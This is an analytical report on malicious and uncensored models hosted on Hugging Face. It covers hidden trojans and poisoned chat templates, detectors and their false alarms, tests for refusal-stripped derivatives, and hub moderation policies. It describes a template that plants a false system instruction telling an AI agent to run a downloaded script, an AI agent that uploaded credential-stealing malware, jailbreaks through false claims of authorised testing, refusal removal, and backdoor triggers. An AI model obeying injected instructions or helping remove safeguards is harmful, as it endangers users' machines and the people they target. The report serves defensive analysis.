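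The download count is a poor guide to how many servers the attacker infected. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, which is not much for thousands of hijacked graphics cards. Attackers may also inflate the counts to make a repository look trustworthy. The Hacker News (2026) reported this suspicion about the fake Privacy Filter, which collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours.

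Attackers can now use AI to do this work. On 24 November 2026 JFrog found that an AI agent had published a fake Llama model containing a program to steal credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the program ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and exposed the agent's passwords. Five hours later the same account published another model under a new name, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no real victims.

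The agent's second model, the most popular Qwen2 counterfeit and the fake Qwen2 model from March all lacked weights. Attackers have a reason to leave weights out, because a real model takes longer to upload and adds nothing to the attack. A hub could therefore look for repositories that are presented as models, have no weights and include code that runs on loading. The check would be easy to run, and I expect few honest uploads would meet all three conditions. However, it would not have caught the next attack, which used real models.

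### The November 2026 scan of GGUF files

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the repositories Düzgün scanned in November 2026 held GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights in total. The scan checked 572,184 chat templates without running them. The five malicious repositories came from two accounts and had 2,428 downloads by the day after the scan.

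An account called Mir2k had published two of the five, both uncensored models that worked normally. Each had a Windows trojan in the unread space at the end of the file. The trojan could steal saved passwords, record from the webcam and mine cryptocurrency. The account uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates, then replaced the templates on the 26th. The new templates contained an instruction to start every answer with a command, and a user who ran that command would extract and start the trojan. People who had downloaded a model before the change got the trojan but not the instruction.

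ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that Mir2k also created 12 empty repositories named after expected but unreleased models. The attacker presumably planned to fill them once people started searching for those names. This is a variant of typosquatting in which a programmer could type the name correctly and still reach the attacker.

The other account, timdedid, had published three identical copies of a small Qwen model. When a user's message contained a common phrase, their template inserted a false system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is not publicly known.

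Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, although Cornelißen found that one of the files was still available from Ollama. The number of victims is unknown, because downloading or loading one of these models did not by itself infect a machine.

Five in 226,310 is about one in 45,000. This is a minimum, because a scan finds only the kinds of attack it looks for. In the lab, Düzgün reproduced two other ways to hide data in GGUF files, and attackers may know of more.

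### False alarms and human review

Suppose Hugging Face had run a detector on the 226,310 repositories with the 0.1% false positive rate of the PyPI trial. It would have wrongly flagged

0.001 × 226,305 ≈ 226

harmless repositories. Even if it had caught all five malicious ones, only 5 of its 231 alerts, or about 2%, would have been right. In the PyPI trial, with the same false positive rate, more than half were.

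| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,263 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 226 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 23 | 18% |
| 0.001% | 2 | 69% |

A hub that removed models automatically at a 0.1% rate would take down about 45 harmless models for every malicious one. A person has to review the alerts first, which is feasible at this scale. The three experts who checked the malware samples for Guo and colleagues spent about 287 hours on 7,787 packages, or just over two minutes each, with software pointing them to the suspicious lines. Model files may well take longer, but at 20 minutes each, one reviewer could check 226 alerts in about two weeks.

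Most of that work would happen only once. Hugging Face gained about 3,100 new repositories a day in 2025, according to its records, so a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate would raise about three false alarms a day, similar to the number in the PyPI trial. Edits to existing repositories would add more. The harder problem may be keeping reviewers alert when nearly everything they see is harmless. Reviewers can also be wrong. The same experts rejected 1,367 packages that earlier collections had listed as malicious, about 18% of those they checked.

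A hub can catch some attacks without a general detector. The header of a GGUF file shows where the last block of weights should end. If the file extends past that point, there is extra data in the unread space. This check needs only the header and the file's length, so the hub wouldn't have to read 2.56 petabytes of weights. A legitimate file might contain a little extra padding, but there is hardly ever a good reason for it to contain an 11-megabyte program.

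Checking templates takes more judgment, but many are presumably identical, because people who repackage a model usually have no reason to change its template. A hub could compare each template with those of the main model families and have people read only the ones that differ. The family records and weight comparisons described earlier would help, since they indicate which template a derivative should have.

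### Rescanning after an edit

Mir2k's change of template shows why a model that has passed a scan may need another after it is edited. Hugging Face scans a repository every time it changes, so the edits on 26 November should have triggered a new scan. A new scan is useful only if the scanner checks the part that changed, and this one wouldn't have helped, because the antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the finished attack either.

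The trojan was in the file from the start, so a check of the file's length could have found it on 22 November. A check of the template alone would have passed the model that day and could not have caught the attack until the 26th. An attack that works entirely through the template, as timdedid's did, could start with a harmless template and leave nothing to find until the template was edited.

Changes to templates and scripts in a published model deserve closer attention than a correction to its model card. The old and new versions usually differ by a few lines, so a reviewer comparing them would easily notice a new instruction to run a command. The hub could keep serving the old version until the check is finished. GitHub now similarly delays some npm releases for a malware scan.

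A simpler protection is for users to record the exact version of a model, so that they keep getting the same files. Asking for a model by name normally gets the newest ones. Cornelißen recommends recording the file's fingerprint too and checking each new version before using it. Even so, a user who had fixed on Mir2k's first version would have avoided the malicious template but kept the trojan.

Unchanged files also need rescanning when scanners improve. Hugging Face used to say it scanned a repository at each change and whenever someone visited its page, but its documentation now mentions only changes. JFrog scans public models every few hours. Repeated scans would raise the same false alarms unless the hub keeps fingerprints of the files that reviewers have cleared. The hub should also record which alert they cleared, because a reviewer who approved a file's Python code may never have looked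 at what follows the weights in the file.

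## Judging whether a derivative is harmful

Suppose the hobbyist strips the refusals from Heron-Ward and uploads the result in safetensors format with the Heron family's ordinary chat template. A malware scanner would correctly pass the upload, because it checks for instructions that attack the machine loading the model, and this repository has none. The danger is that the model will help its user write a fake letter from a bank or break into somebody else's computer. To find out whether it will, somebody has to run the model or find other evidence of how it behaves.

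A derivative can become more dangerous than its parent by complying with requests the parent would refuse, or by becoming able to do tasks the parent would fail. Either change can happen without the other, and an examiner learns little about one by testing for the other.

### Lost refusals and added ability

Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 measured refusals and ability separately. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues published the results on 29 September 2026 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. *Китайцы выложили в открытый доступ карманную фабрику цифрового оружия* (Antipov, 2026) gives many of the figures.

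To measure ability, the researchers asked GLM-5.3 to write working attacks on known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, the 12% mentioned earlier. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, succeeded in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. Older models, including GLM-5.2, scored around zero. A researcher also gave GLM-5.3 a copy of a popular browser. Within a day, it had found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that could let a web page read any file on a visitor's computer.

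In the refusal tests, the unmodified model refused every direct order to attack a remote system. When the researchers falsely claimed to be doing authorised security testing, it complied 64% of the time, and another simple technique raised that to 92%. After they altered the weights to remove its refusals, it complied every time. The alteration took about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost roughly $4,400. The model's general and hacking abilities hardly changed, so this is a clear case of a derivative that lost refusals without gaining ability.

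GLM-5.3 is a good example of added ability. According to Antipov, Z.ai used the same base model for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and got the improvement from further training. That training raised the success rate on the V8 flaws from about zero to 12%. A hub therefore can't assume that a derivative is no more capable than its parent. But Z.ai is a large developer with its own training systems, and a hobbyist with one graphics card is unlikely to produce a similar jump.

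Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its report favours its own safeguards, so results from other testers are useful. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking, about four months behind the best American systems. The security company Irregular tested the model on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result so far for an openly available model.

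The open models from which people make uncensored copies are catching up with closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and another recent open model matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

### Names and model cards

The easiest way to look for a harmful derivative is to read the model's name and card, and some uploaders are open about what their models do. Stokel-Walker found a GLM-5.3 derivative described on its card as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its makers claim to have tested it by producing working ransomware and programs that record a victim's typing. Another maker, Audnai, claims that one of its derivatives refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. These claims are advertising and may be exaggerated, but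 a hub can reasonably treat them as evidence of the makers' intent.

But the uploader can change this evidence in a minute. Audnai's blandly named GLM-5.3 derivative outlasted the one advertised for offensive cyber use. If a hub acts only on how uploaders name and describe their models, they will learn which words to avoid.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* tested how well descriptions identify uncensored models when uploaders have little reason to hide anything. Its test set had 1,218 uncensored models and 1,218 with their safeguards in place, so guessing would be right half the time. A keyword search classified 74% correctly. A language model given each model's name, description and other records classified 85% correctly. The 10a Labs census used a similar method with a newer language model, which may make fewer mistakes.

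### Links to known models and accounts

Lin and colleagues improved on these results by adding the connections between models. ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B shows how this works. Its card doesn't mention safeguards, but it does name a training dataset that is known to contain harmful material. Anyone who knows about the dataset can infer that the model is probably uncensored. The model later complied with 93% of harmful test requests. (Its name is also something of a clue.)

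The researchers drew a graph of 17,104 language models and 1,309 datasets, with a link wherever one was made from another. They turned each card into a list of 4,096 numbers and trained a program, UFinder, to combine each item's numbers with those of its neighbours:

new description of v = Σ α(v,u) × W × h(u)

Here h(u) is the list of numbers for a neighbour u, W is a table of weights that the program learns, and α(v,u) is the attention that v pays to u, which it also learns. The sum runs over all the neighbours. A much simplified example shows the effect. If a model with a blank card has two parents with "uncensored" scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and the program gives them attention of 0.7 and 0.3, the model's own score is

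0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

and the program would label it uncensored.

UFinder was right for 98.85% of the labelled models. A simpler method, which passes labels along the links and ignores the descriptions, was right for 87%. UFinder then used this small labelled set to classify 11,598 models as uncensored.

The 98.85% figure would probably be lower in real use, because the labelled models were easy to tell apart. The uncensored ones came from a directory of such models or had an "Uncensored" tag. The others came from companies and other established organisations, and their descriptions mentioned safety training. A hub would have more difficulty judging a hobbyist's upload with a vague model card, and the test set had few if any of those. The researchers also found most of the 17,104 models by searching for terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW", so, like 10a Labs, they could miss uncensored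 models whose makers don't describe them that way.

Lin and colleagues checked 84 of the 11,598 models that UFinder had labelled uncensored and judged that all 84 were. They had picked twelve at random for each of four production methods and then added the base models, so the 84 are not a random sample of the whole set. Even in a random sample of that size, finding no errors would be compatible with an error rate of up to 3.5%, or about 400 models.

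Their definition of "uncensored" is also wider than the one used here. It includes any model without proper safeguards, such as the original Mistral-7B, which was never trained to refuse requests and accounts for 20 million downloads. The total of 11,598 therefore isn't comparable with the 10a Labs count.

Even if UFinder kept its accuracy on ordinary uploads, it would make many mistakes across a whole hub. Suppose that 12,000 of Hugging Face's 441,895 text-generation models were uncensored. The program would find nearly all of them, but at an error rate of 1.15% it would also flag

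0.0115 × 429,895 ≈ 4,900

ordinary models, so about three in ten of its alerts would be wrong. That is good enough for choosing which models to test and not good enough for removing them.

UFinder wrongly labelled Meta's Llama-3.2-1B as uncensored because the model's card includes a disclaimer about unpredictable output. It can also miss an uncensored item that has more links to ordinary models than to uncensored ones.

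The account that uploaded a model is weaker evidence of harm than the model's parentage. An upload from an account that has published many uncensored models is worth checking, but the owner can avoid that scrutiny by opening a new account for free. Account history can also cast suspicion on harmless models, because redistributors copy almost anything. Uncensored copies made up under 2% of the models from one of the three largest redistributors, so a hub that treated everything from that account as suspect would nearly always be wrong.

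### Behavioural tests against the parent

The most direct test is to send the same harmful requests to the derivative and its parent and compare how often each complies. The comparison is necessary because ordinary models also comply with some harmful requests. When Lin and colleagues sent 55 requests to each of 106 models, the uncensored ones complied 69% of the time and the others 23%, so a derivative that complies 23% of the time may be no more compliant than its parent.

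Test results also depend on the kind of request. The uncensored models complied with 89% of requests about malware but only 40% of requests for adult content, so a hub that tested only for adult content would have missed much of the difference.

The researchers counted an answer as compliant if it contained none of 227 common refusal phrases. This measure can count off-topic rambling as compliance, so they also had two language models rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Answers from the uncensored models averaged more than 4, while those from the other models tested averaged less than 2.

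Fifty or so requests are enough to detect a model that has lost nearly all its refusals, but not a partial loss. Suppose the parent complies with 20% of requests and the derivative with 30%. With 55 requests each, the uncertainty in the difference (its standard error) is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 55 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 55) = 0.08

or 8 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be chance. An examiner would need about 290 requests to detect such a gap four times out of five. Somewhat fewer might do if the same requests tend to succeed with both models.

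Testing a model only with direct requests can make it look safer than it is. GLM-5.3 refused every direct order to attack, but complied with 64% of them when they came with a false story. An uncensored copy complied with 100% either way, so a test that used only direct orders would have overstated the difference between the two models.

If a hub's test requests are public, an uploader can train a derivative to refuse those requests and comply with all others, so the hub should keep its requests private and change them regularly. A hidden trigger is harder to deal with because the model behaves normally until a user types a particular phrase, so no list of test requests can rule one out. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could produce this kind of behaviour.

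### Inspecting an image model without making images

Some harmful behaviour is illegal to test for. Bengio and colleagues describe modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In many countries, an examiner who tested such a model by prompting it for this material would be committing a crime.

Budd, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, propose a way around this. They aim to find out, without generating any pictures, whether somebody fine-tuned an image model on illegal ones. They also assume that the maker may have disguised the prompts that produce the illegal images, so searching for obvious words would fail.

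The proposal, from the University of Bristol, combines four kinds of check. The first examines embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words and images. The second classifies trajectories, the many small steps by which an image model turns random noise into a picture. The early steps might indicate what the picture will show before anything is visible. The third inspects the weights directly, and the fourth encodes the whole network in a form that can be compared with others.

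Nobody had tested the combination when the proposal came out in February 2026, so its false positive rate is unknown. The proposal describes the combination as promising and recommends controlled experiments. A hub could not responsibly accuse someone of a serious crime on this evidence, but it might one day use such a tool to decide which adapters to refer to an organisation legally allowed to examine them.

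Researchers can run experiments of this kind with a harmless substitute for the illegal material. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) did so in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* to study a different protection, which is to remove all pictures of children from a model's training data. They found that current detection software can't find them all. Researchers can use a substitute to measure how well a method works in general, but not to find out what somebody used to train a particular adapter.

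For language models, inspecting the weights is probably most useful for deciding which models to run. Subtracting the parent's weights shows how much changed and in which layers, but someone still has to run the model to learn what the change did. Heretic produced more than half of the new uncensored originals in early 2026, so a detector that recognised its usual changes might find many of them. A maker could evade such a detector, though, by using another method or training the model a little more afterwards.

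### Harm that nobody intended

Some makers weaken a model's refusals by accident. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers, and both models then complied with harmful requests more often than before. A likely reason is that ordinary data contains few refusals, so the new training does nothing to reinforce them.

Later research has made the problem look harder to measure. In 2025 Kathleen Fraser and colleagues found that seemingly unimportant changes to the fine-tuning setup could lead to quite different safety scores. The makers of Heron-Nurse could train it twice on the same questions, get a less safe model the second time, and have no reason to suspect it. A hub therefore has to test the uploaded version itself, because a good result for another model fine-tuned on the same data isn't a reliable guide.

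Fine-tuning on one subject can also cause harmful behavior on others. Bengio and colleagues report that models fine-tuned to write insecure computer code went on to give malicious advice on unrelated topics. The researchers chose faulty data deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often this happens by accident. But a test confined to a derivative's own subject could miss the problem, so testers should ask Heron-Nurse about fraud and weapons as well as medicines.

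Merges can take on faults from any parent. In 2024 Hasan Hammoud and colleagues found that popular ways of merging models passed on the unsafe behaviour of one badly aligned parent along with the useful skills of the others. The company considering Heron-Clinic should therefore worry about Heron-Talk, the anonymous model that makes up a fifth of it. If Heron-Nurse and Heron-Law refuse 90% of harmful requests and Heron-Talk refuses 10%, the weighted average is

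0.5 × 90% + 0.3 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%

but the merge may not refuse anything like 74%. Averaging the weights doesn't average the behaviour, so the company has to test the merge itself. The list of parents is still useful, because a fault already known in one of them tells the company what to test for.

A behavioural test can't distinguish refusals weakened by accident from a deliberate attempt to remove them that only partly worked. The model card and the maker's other uploads are better evidence of intent. Someone who publishes a nursing model with weakened refusals would probably want to know, and sending them the test results may be enough to get the model fixed.

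### What it would cost to test every upload

The cost of testing a model depends mostly on whether the hub tests refusals or ability. Anthropic's figures of 2,200 hours and $4,400 imply that a graphics card costs $2 an hour. Installing a model takes at least ten minutes, according to *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. If about 300 requests take another twenty minutes, a test of refusals takes half an hour and costs $1. A very large model such as GLM-5.3 needs several cards and would cost more.

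Testing hacking ability costs far more because each task takes hours. In Anthropic's research, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 worked for eight hours to turn two known flaws into a working attack, which cost $20.40. Running 100 such tasks would cost about $2,000.

Hugging Face gained about 3,100 repositories a day in 2025, and 2,875 models accounted for half of all downloads. On those figures, the costs would be:

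| Test | Every new upload, per year | The 2,875 most downloaded models, once |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals ($1 per model) | $1.1 million | $2,900 |
| Hacking ability ($2,000 per model) | $2.3 billion | $5.8 million |

Hugging Face could probably afford to test whether every upload refuses harmful requests, but people would need to read some of the answers. If one upload in a hundred needed twenty minutes of review, that would take about ten hours a day. Testing every upload's hacking ability is not feasible.

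Testing only popular models is much cheaper, but the tests come after many people have downloaded them. It also misses models that few people download but many use. A hub could instead test refusals when a model is uploaded and keep the expensive tests for strong base models. It can assume that a derivative that has lost its refusals but changed little else has roughly its parent's abilities. Derivatives with a lot of further training would also get the expensive tests, especially if their makers advertise skill at hacking.

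Family records further reduce the amount of testing needed, because many uploads are repackaged copies. A hub could test each original, compare weights to confirm that the copies match, and give them the same result. Rounding the weights can change behaviour slightly, so testing a few copies as well would be sensible.

### The dispute over uncensored models

A test can show that a derivative has lost its refusals, but people disagree about whether that makes it harmful. Weidmann, who calls trained refusals "censorship", argues that removing them doesn't mean anyone will use the model for a crime. On this view, people should decide for themselves what a program on their own computer will answer. Refusals also hinder security testers, who need to write attacks to check whether their clients' systems can withstand them.

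Capable open models help defenders, and Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3 can too. Antipov cites Aikido, a security company that built a tool on GLM-5.3 to find flaws in software without sending the code to an outside service. In Aikido's tests, GLM-5.3 found 25 of 32 known flaws in at least one of three runs. But this supports publishing weights more than removing refusals, because most models will help people look for flaws in their own code.

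Critics object to the scale of distribution. George Kurtz, the head of the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November 2026 that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails". His company sells protection against cyberattacks, but the cost of removing a model's refusals gives his argument some support. A ransomware gang could easily pay the $4,400 needed for GLM-5.3, while a teenager or a petty fraudster probably couldn't afford it and wouldn't know how to do it. Once one person has paid and uploaded the result, everyone else can download it free. Even Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make such removals possible, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn".

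The two sides would disagree less if they compared each uncensored model with what people can already get from its parent. GLM-5.3's refusals are so weak that an uncensored copy gives both criminals and honest security testers only a modest advantage over the original. The critics' case is strongest when the parent is highly capable and its refusals had withstood ordinary attempts to bypass them, because the upload then gives many people capabilities they could not otherwise have had.

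## Writing a hub's rules and enforcing them

A hub has to decide what to do with uncensored models while people are still arguing about them. Hugging Face faced an early case in the summer of 2022, before it had rules for such cases. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model, on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan message board known for hate speech. He used the resulting model, GPT-4chan, to post more than 30,000 messages on the same board, and uploaded the model to Hugging Face.

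Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that the model could stay if Kilcher added more warnings and turned off the features that let visitors use it with one click. The staff eventually blocked all access because they found no licence or gate that would restrict the model to research. One user objected that "a model is a tool".

Gorwa and Veale (2024) recount this episode in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, a study of how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai handled disputed uploads up to late 2023. They argue that models are harder to moderate than posts or pictures because a model can both contain harmful material and be used to make more of it.

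### Judging a model by its use

Moderators can't see what a model contains by looking at it, as they can with a picture. GPT-J memorised at least 1% of its training data, and the right prompt can make it reproduce some of that text. A model can also combine scattered facts about a person into a profile that nobody wrote. The hub often can't see the training data, so it may learn of such material only after people have started using the model.

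Gorwa and Veale suggest that moderators who treat a model as a tool could consider what its maker intended, what people have done with it, or what they are likely to do with it given its abilities. Intent is the easiest to judge, because the model's name and model card usually give some indication. A hub has to follow events outside its own site to learn about actual misuse, and it has to understand what the model can do to judge likely misuse.

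Judging whether a model is likely to be misused has become easier since 2023, at least where a quick test of its refusals is enough, but actual misuse is as hard to observe as ever.

### What the written rules cover

Hugging Face's current content policy is dated 10 April 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. One clause bans content "designed to" disrupt systems or gain unauthorised access to them. Another bans content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*.

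The second clause is hard to apply to a model, which generates nothing until somebody prompts it. The clause could be read narrowly to cover a repository containing a trojan, or broadly to cover any model that will write malware on request, which would include most uncensored models and many ordinary ones. Hugging Face hosts thousands of uncensored models, so it evidently prefers something closer to the narrow reading.

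The policy also bans sexual content created without explicit consent and all sexual content involving minors, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. A file doesn't show whether anyone consented. A user can make pornographic pictures of an actress by combining an adapter that reproduces her face with an adapter for pornography. Neither file clearly breaks the rule, because the first is not in itself sexual content and the second may depict nobody in particular. This gap matters more since Civitai banned models of real people, because users have re-uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

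A newer clause comes closer to a rule about what a model can do. Before uploading anything, all account holders must take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face added this requirement in late 2025 after pressure from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, which says the company must enforce it whenever it learns of a breach.

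Taken literally, the clause could cover many uncensored language models, because removing a model's refusals increases, rather than minimises, the risk that it will write terrorist propaganda. But the policy extracts that ConductAtlas published do not define "appropriate steps", so an uploader could argue that a warning on the model card is enough.

GitHub puts more weight on presentation. It bans projects that are "designed for, encourage, promote, support, or suggest" the use of AI tools to make child abuse material, terrorist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. It judges a project by its configuration, marketing, documentation, links to outside sites and the kind of help its maintainers give users. This is a better test than reading the model card alone, because a maker can quickly clean up a card but still has to advertise somewhere to attract customers.

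GitHub is much more permissive about hacking tools, partly because of a mistake in 2021. It removed a researcher's code showing how to exploit flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server made by GitHub's parent company. Hacking groups were already using the flaws, but security researchers routinely publish such code once a fix is out, and many of them were angry about the removal. GitHub's *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021) then proposed to distinguish actively harmful content from code posted for research. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) announced the final rule, which expressly permits dual-use security tools, meaning those that help both attackers and defenders.

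Under the current version, GitHub restricts such a tool only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when attackers are using GitHub itself to deliver it. GitHub usually starts by requiring a login, and lifts the restriction afterwards where it can. Like the researcher's code, an uncensored model does nothing until somebody runs it. But unlike a published exploit, which becomes less useful as people install the fix, a model that is good at hacking can be used to exploit the next flaw.

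PyPI based its policy on GitHub's but reversed the exception for dual-use security content. It does not accept such content, even for research, on the grounds that PyPI is for installing and running code. GitHub takes the same view of npm. The stricter rule makes sense for a registry, since a programmer who mistypes a name can install a dangerous package by accident. A hub like Hugging Face is harder to classify because people use it both to study models and to load them automatically into products.

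Registries also have simple rules that need no judgment about dual use. PyPI's *Name Retention* treats an empty package as name squatting and allows its removal. The maintainers can also block certain names in advance for security reasons. A similar rule on empty packages would have let Hugging Face delete Mir2k's 12 empty repositories, which were named after unreleased models, before they contained anything to scan. PyPI also bans code that hides what it does. A hub could apply that rule to scripts and chat templates, but not to weights, because nobody can read them.

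| Host | What the rule restricts | What the decision depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Content for breaking into systems | Design |
| Hugging Face | Sexual content made without consent | Consent of the person shown |
| Hugging Face | Uploads that could produce child abuse or pro-terror material | Capability and the uploader's precautions |
| GitHub | AI tools for sexual abuse or terrorist material | Design and marketing |
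| GitHub | Security tools in a live attack | Actual use |
| PyPI | Malware, including research samples | Design, which reviewers can usually read in the code |
| PyPI | Empty packages | Contents |

None of these rules bans a model simply for lacking refusals.

### Uneven enforcement

In 2022 and 2023 Hugging Face removed two models that imitated the singing voice of China's president, Xi Jinping. Staff based one removal on the licence of the underlying software, which prohibited "religious and political activities". 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that similar models of Joe Biden's voice stayed up. Hugging Face may have had a reason to treat them differently, such as a complaint about the Xi models and not the Biden ones. However, it had published only a partly redacted request for one of the Xi removals and none for the other.

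The case also shows the danger of enforcing any licence an uploader or toolmaker writes. Gorwa and Veale point out that some of these licences contain vague or contested terms, and that a hub enforcing them has to decide what counts as political. The hub can then remove satire under a rule it would never have written itself.

Enforcement against uncensored models looks similarly uneven. More than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had tags marking them as uncensored in July 2026, according to Stokel-Walker. 10a Labs had found 12,182 in March by also searching descriptions, so many makers probably don't use the tags. In early October Hugging Face removed Audnai's GLM-5.3 derivative, whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. Other models with equally direct advertising stayed up, including another GLM-5.3 derivative, whose makers claimed to have tested it on ransomware, and versions of DeepSeek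 4.1.

Stokel-Walker asked Hugging Face why it had removed one such model and not the others, but the company did not answer. It may have acted on a complaint about that model alone, or it may have been working through a list. Either would be a more ordinary explanation than an undisclosed rule for treating the models differently.

If marketing was the reason for the removal, the rule behind it has some merit. Advertising a model for attacks attracts people who want to carry them out, and banning such advertising makes the model harder for them to find. The rule also still lets novelists and security testers use models without refusals. But it hardly affects availability, since Audnai's blandly named derivative stayed up.

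A capability rule would avoid this problem but create a larger one. A hub that banned GLM-5.3's uncensored derivatives for what they can do would have trouble explaining why it kept Z.ai's original, because the original's refusals are easy to bypass and the derivatives are hardly better at hacking.

### An audit of hosted apps

Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, small web apps that let visitors use a model in the browser. The fullest test of how the company's rules work for these apps is *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), which the research group AI Forensics published in July. It covers non-consensual intimate imagery, mainly fake nude pictures of real people, and has three parts.

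On 25 June the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each. They had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the source code of the Spaces that produce images or video and look for any moderation. Only 3% checked their outputs, and none checked the prompts or pictures users submitted. Most of those that checked outputs used a filter that comes with Stable Diffusion and blocks sexually explicit results.

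The researchers then identified the nine models behind the leading image-editing Spaces and gave each one an AI-generated picture of a person, with a plain request to undress the person. Seven models complied. The researchers did not try to get around safeguards, so the result shows what an unskilled user could do.

In the last part of the study, the researchers put up their own image-editing Spaces and recorded what people asked for over a week. The apps returned an error message to every request instead of a picture. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 submissions in 33 languages. Google's Gemma 4 model classed 73% of them, or about 790, as sexual. Of those, 83% were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of the people targeted were women. About 53 of the sexual requests, or 6.7%, targeted a minor. Recognisable public figures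 accounted for only 3.6% of all requests, so a filter that protects celebrities would miss nearly all the victims.

The evidence for missing safeguards is strong, though the 3% figure is somewhat uncertain. It covers only moderation that an app's author wrote into the code, so it could miss filters in outside services the app calls. It also depends on GLM-5.2 reading the code correctly. The audit left out private and gated Spaces.

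The 73% is less reliable as a measure of what people do on Hugging Face. It counts distinct submissions rather than people, so someone who got an error and reworded the request would count twice, and people with a sexual request may be more persistent than people who want to remove a background. New, unknown Spaces may also attract users whom better-known apps have turned away. The true share could therefore be lower or higher, although Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces for sexual use. They checked a subset of Gemma's labels by hand but reported no error rate, and they couldn't tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people.

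Still, the lack of filters would matter even if the finding were much too high. If only a tenth of requests were for fake nudes, an app with thousands of users would produce a great many of them, and Hugging Face's own policy forbids them.

Hugging Face saw the findings before publication. Bouchaud and Semenzin included some of its feedback but did not say which parts of the audit reflect that feedback or quote a reply. On 5 August AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can generate such images. It had run the tool on Hugging Face's Spaces and found apps that can. A hub could run a tool like this before listing a new app, provided it first measured how often the tool wrongly flags harmless apps.

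### Controls for apps and for files

Hugging Face has far more control over a Space than over a stored model, because requests to a hosted app pass through machines that the hub runs or rents. The hub can refuse a prompt, examine an uploaded photograph, check the result before the user sees it, or stop the app. Few authors add filters themselves, so the hub would have to supply them or make them a condition of listing. A filter that works for every app would take some effort to build, because apps handle inputs and outputs differently.

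False alarms are less of an obstacle here than in malware scanning, because the abuse is so common. Take 1,000 requests like those in the audit, of which about 606 sought to undress or sexualise somebody. A filter that caught 90% of these and wrongly blocked 5% of the rest would stop

0.9 × 606 ≈ 545 abusive requests and 0.05 × 394 ≈ 20 others.

About 96% of the filter's blocks would be correct. In the malware example, only 2% of the detector's flags were correct, even though its false positive rate was much lower. The filter would still let through about 61 abusive requests, and on an app with more ordinary users, a larger share of its blocks would be mistakes.

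Anyone with the skill to run the model at home can avoid the filter entirely, which limits what filters can achieve. Filters are still worth having, because the main attraction of a Space is that it requires no skill.

For stored files, the hub can only affect how people find and download them. Its mildest option is a label. Hugging Face's "Not for All Audiences" tag puts a warning in front of the repository's page, but visitors can click through it or turn such warnings off. A script that downloads the model by name never displays the page. The label may protect visitors from seeing unwanted content, but it doesn't protect the people whom the model's users harm.

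Delisting keeps a model out of rankings and recommendations. It reduces casual downloads, but people who already know the model's name can still find it. Outsiders cannot see when a hub delists a model, so they cannot check whether it applies the practice fairly. Gorwa and Veale note that without public reporting, it is difficult to tell how much Hugging Face relies on delisting.

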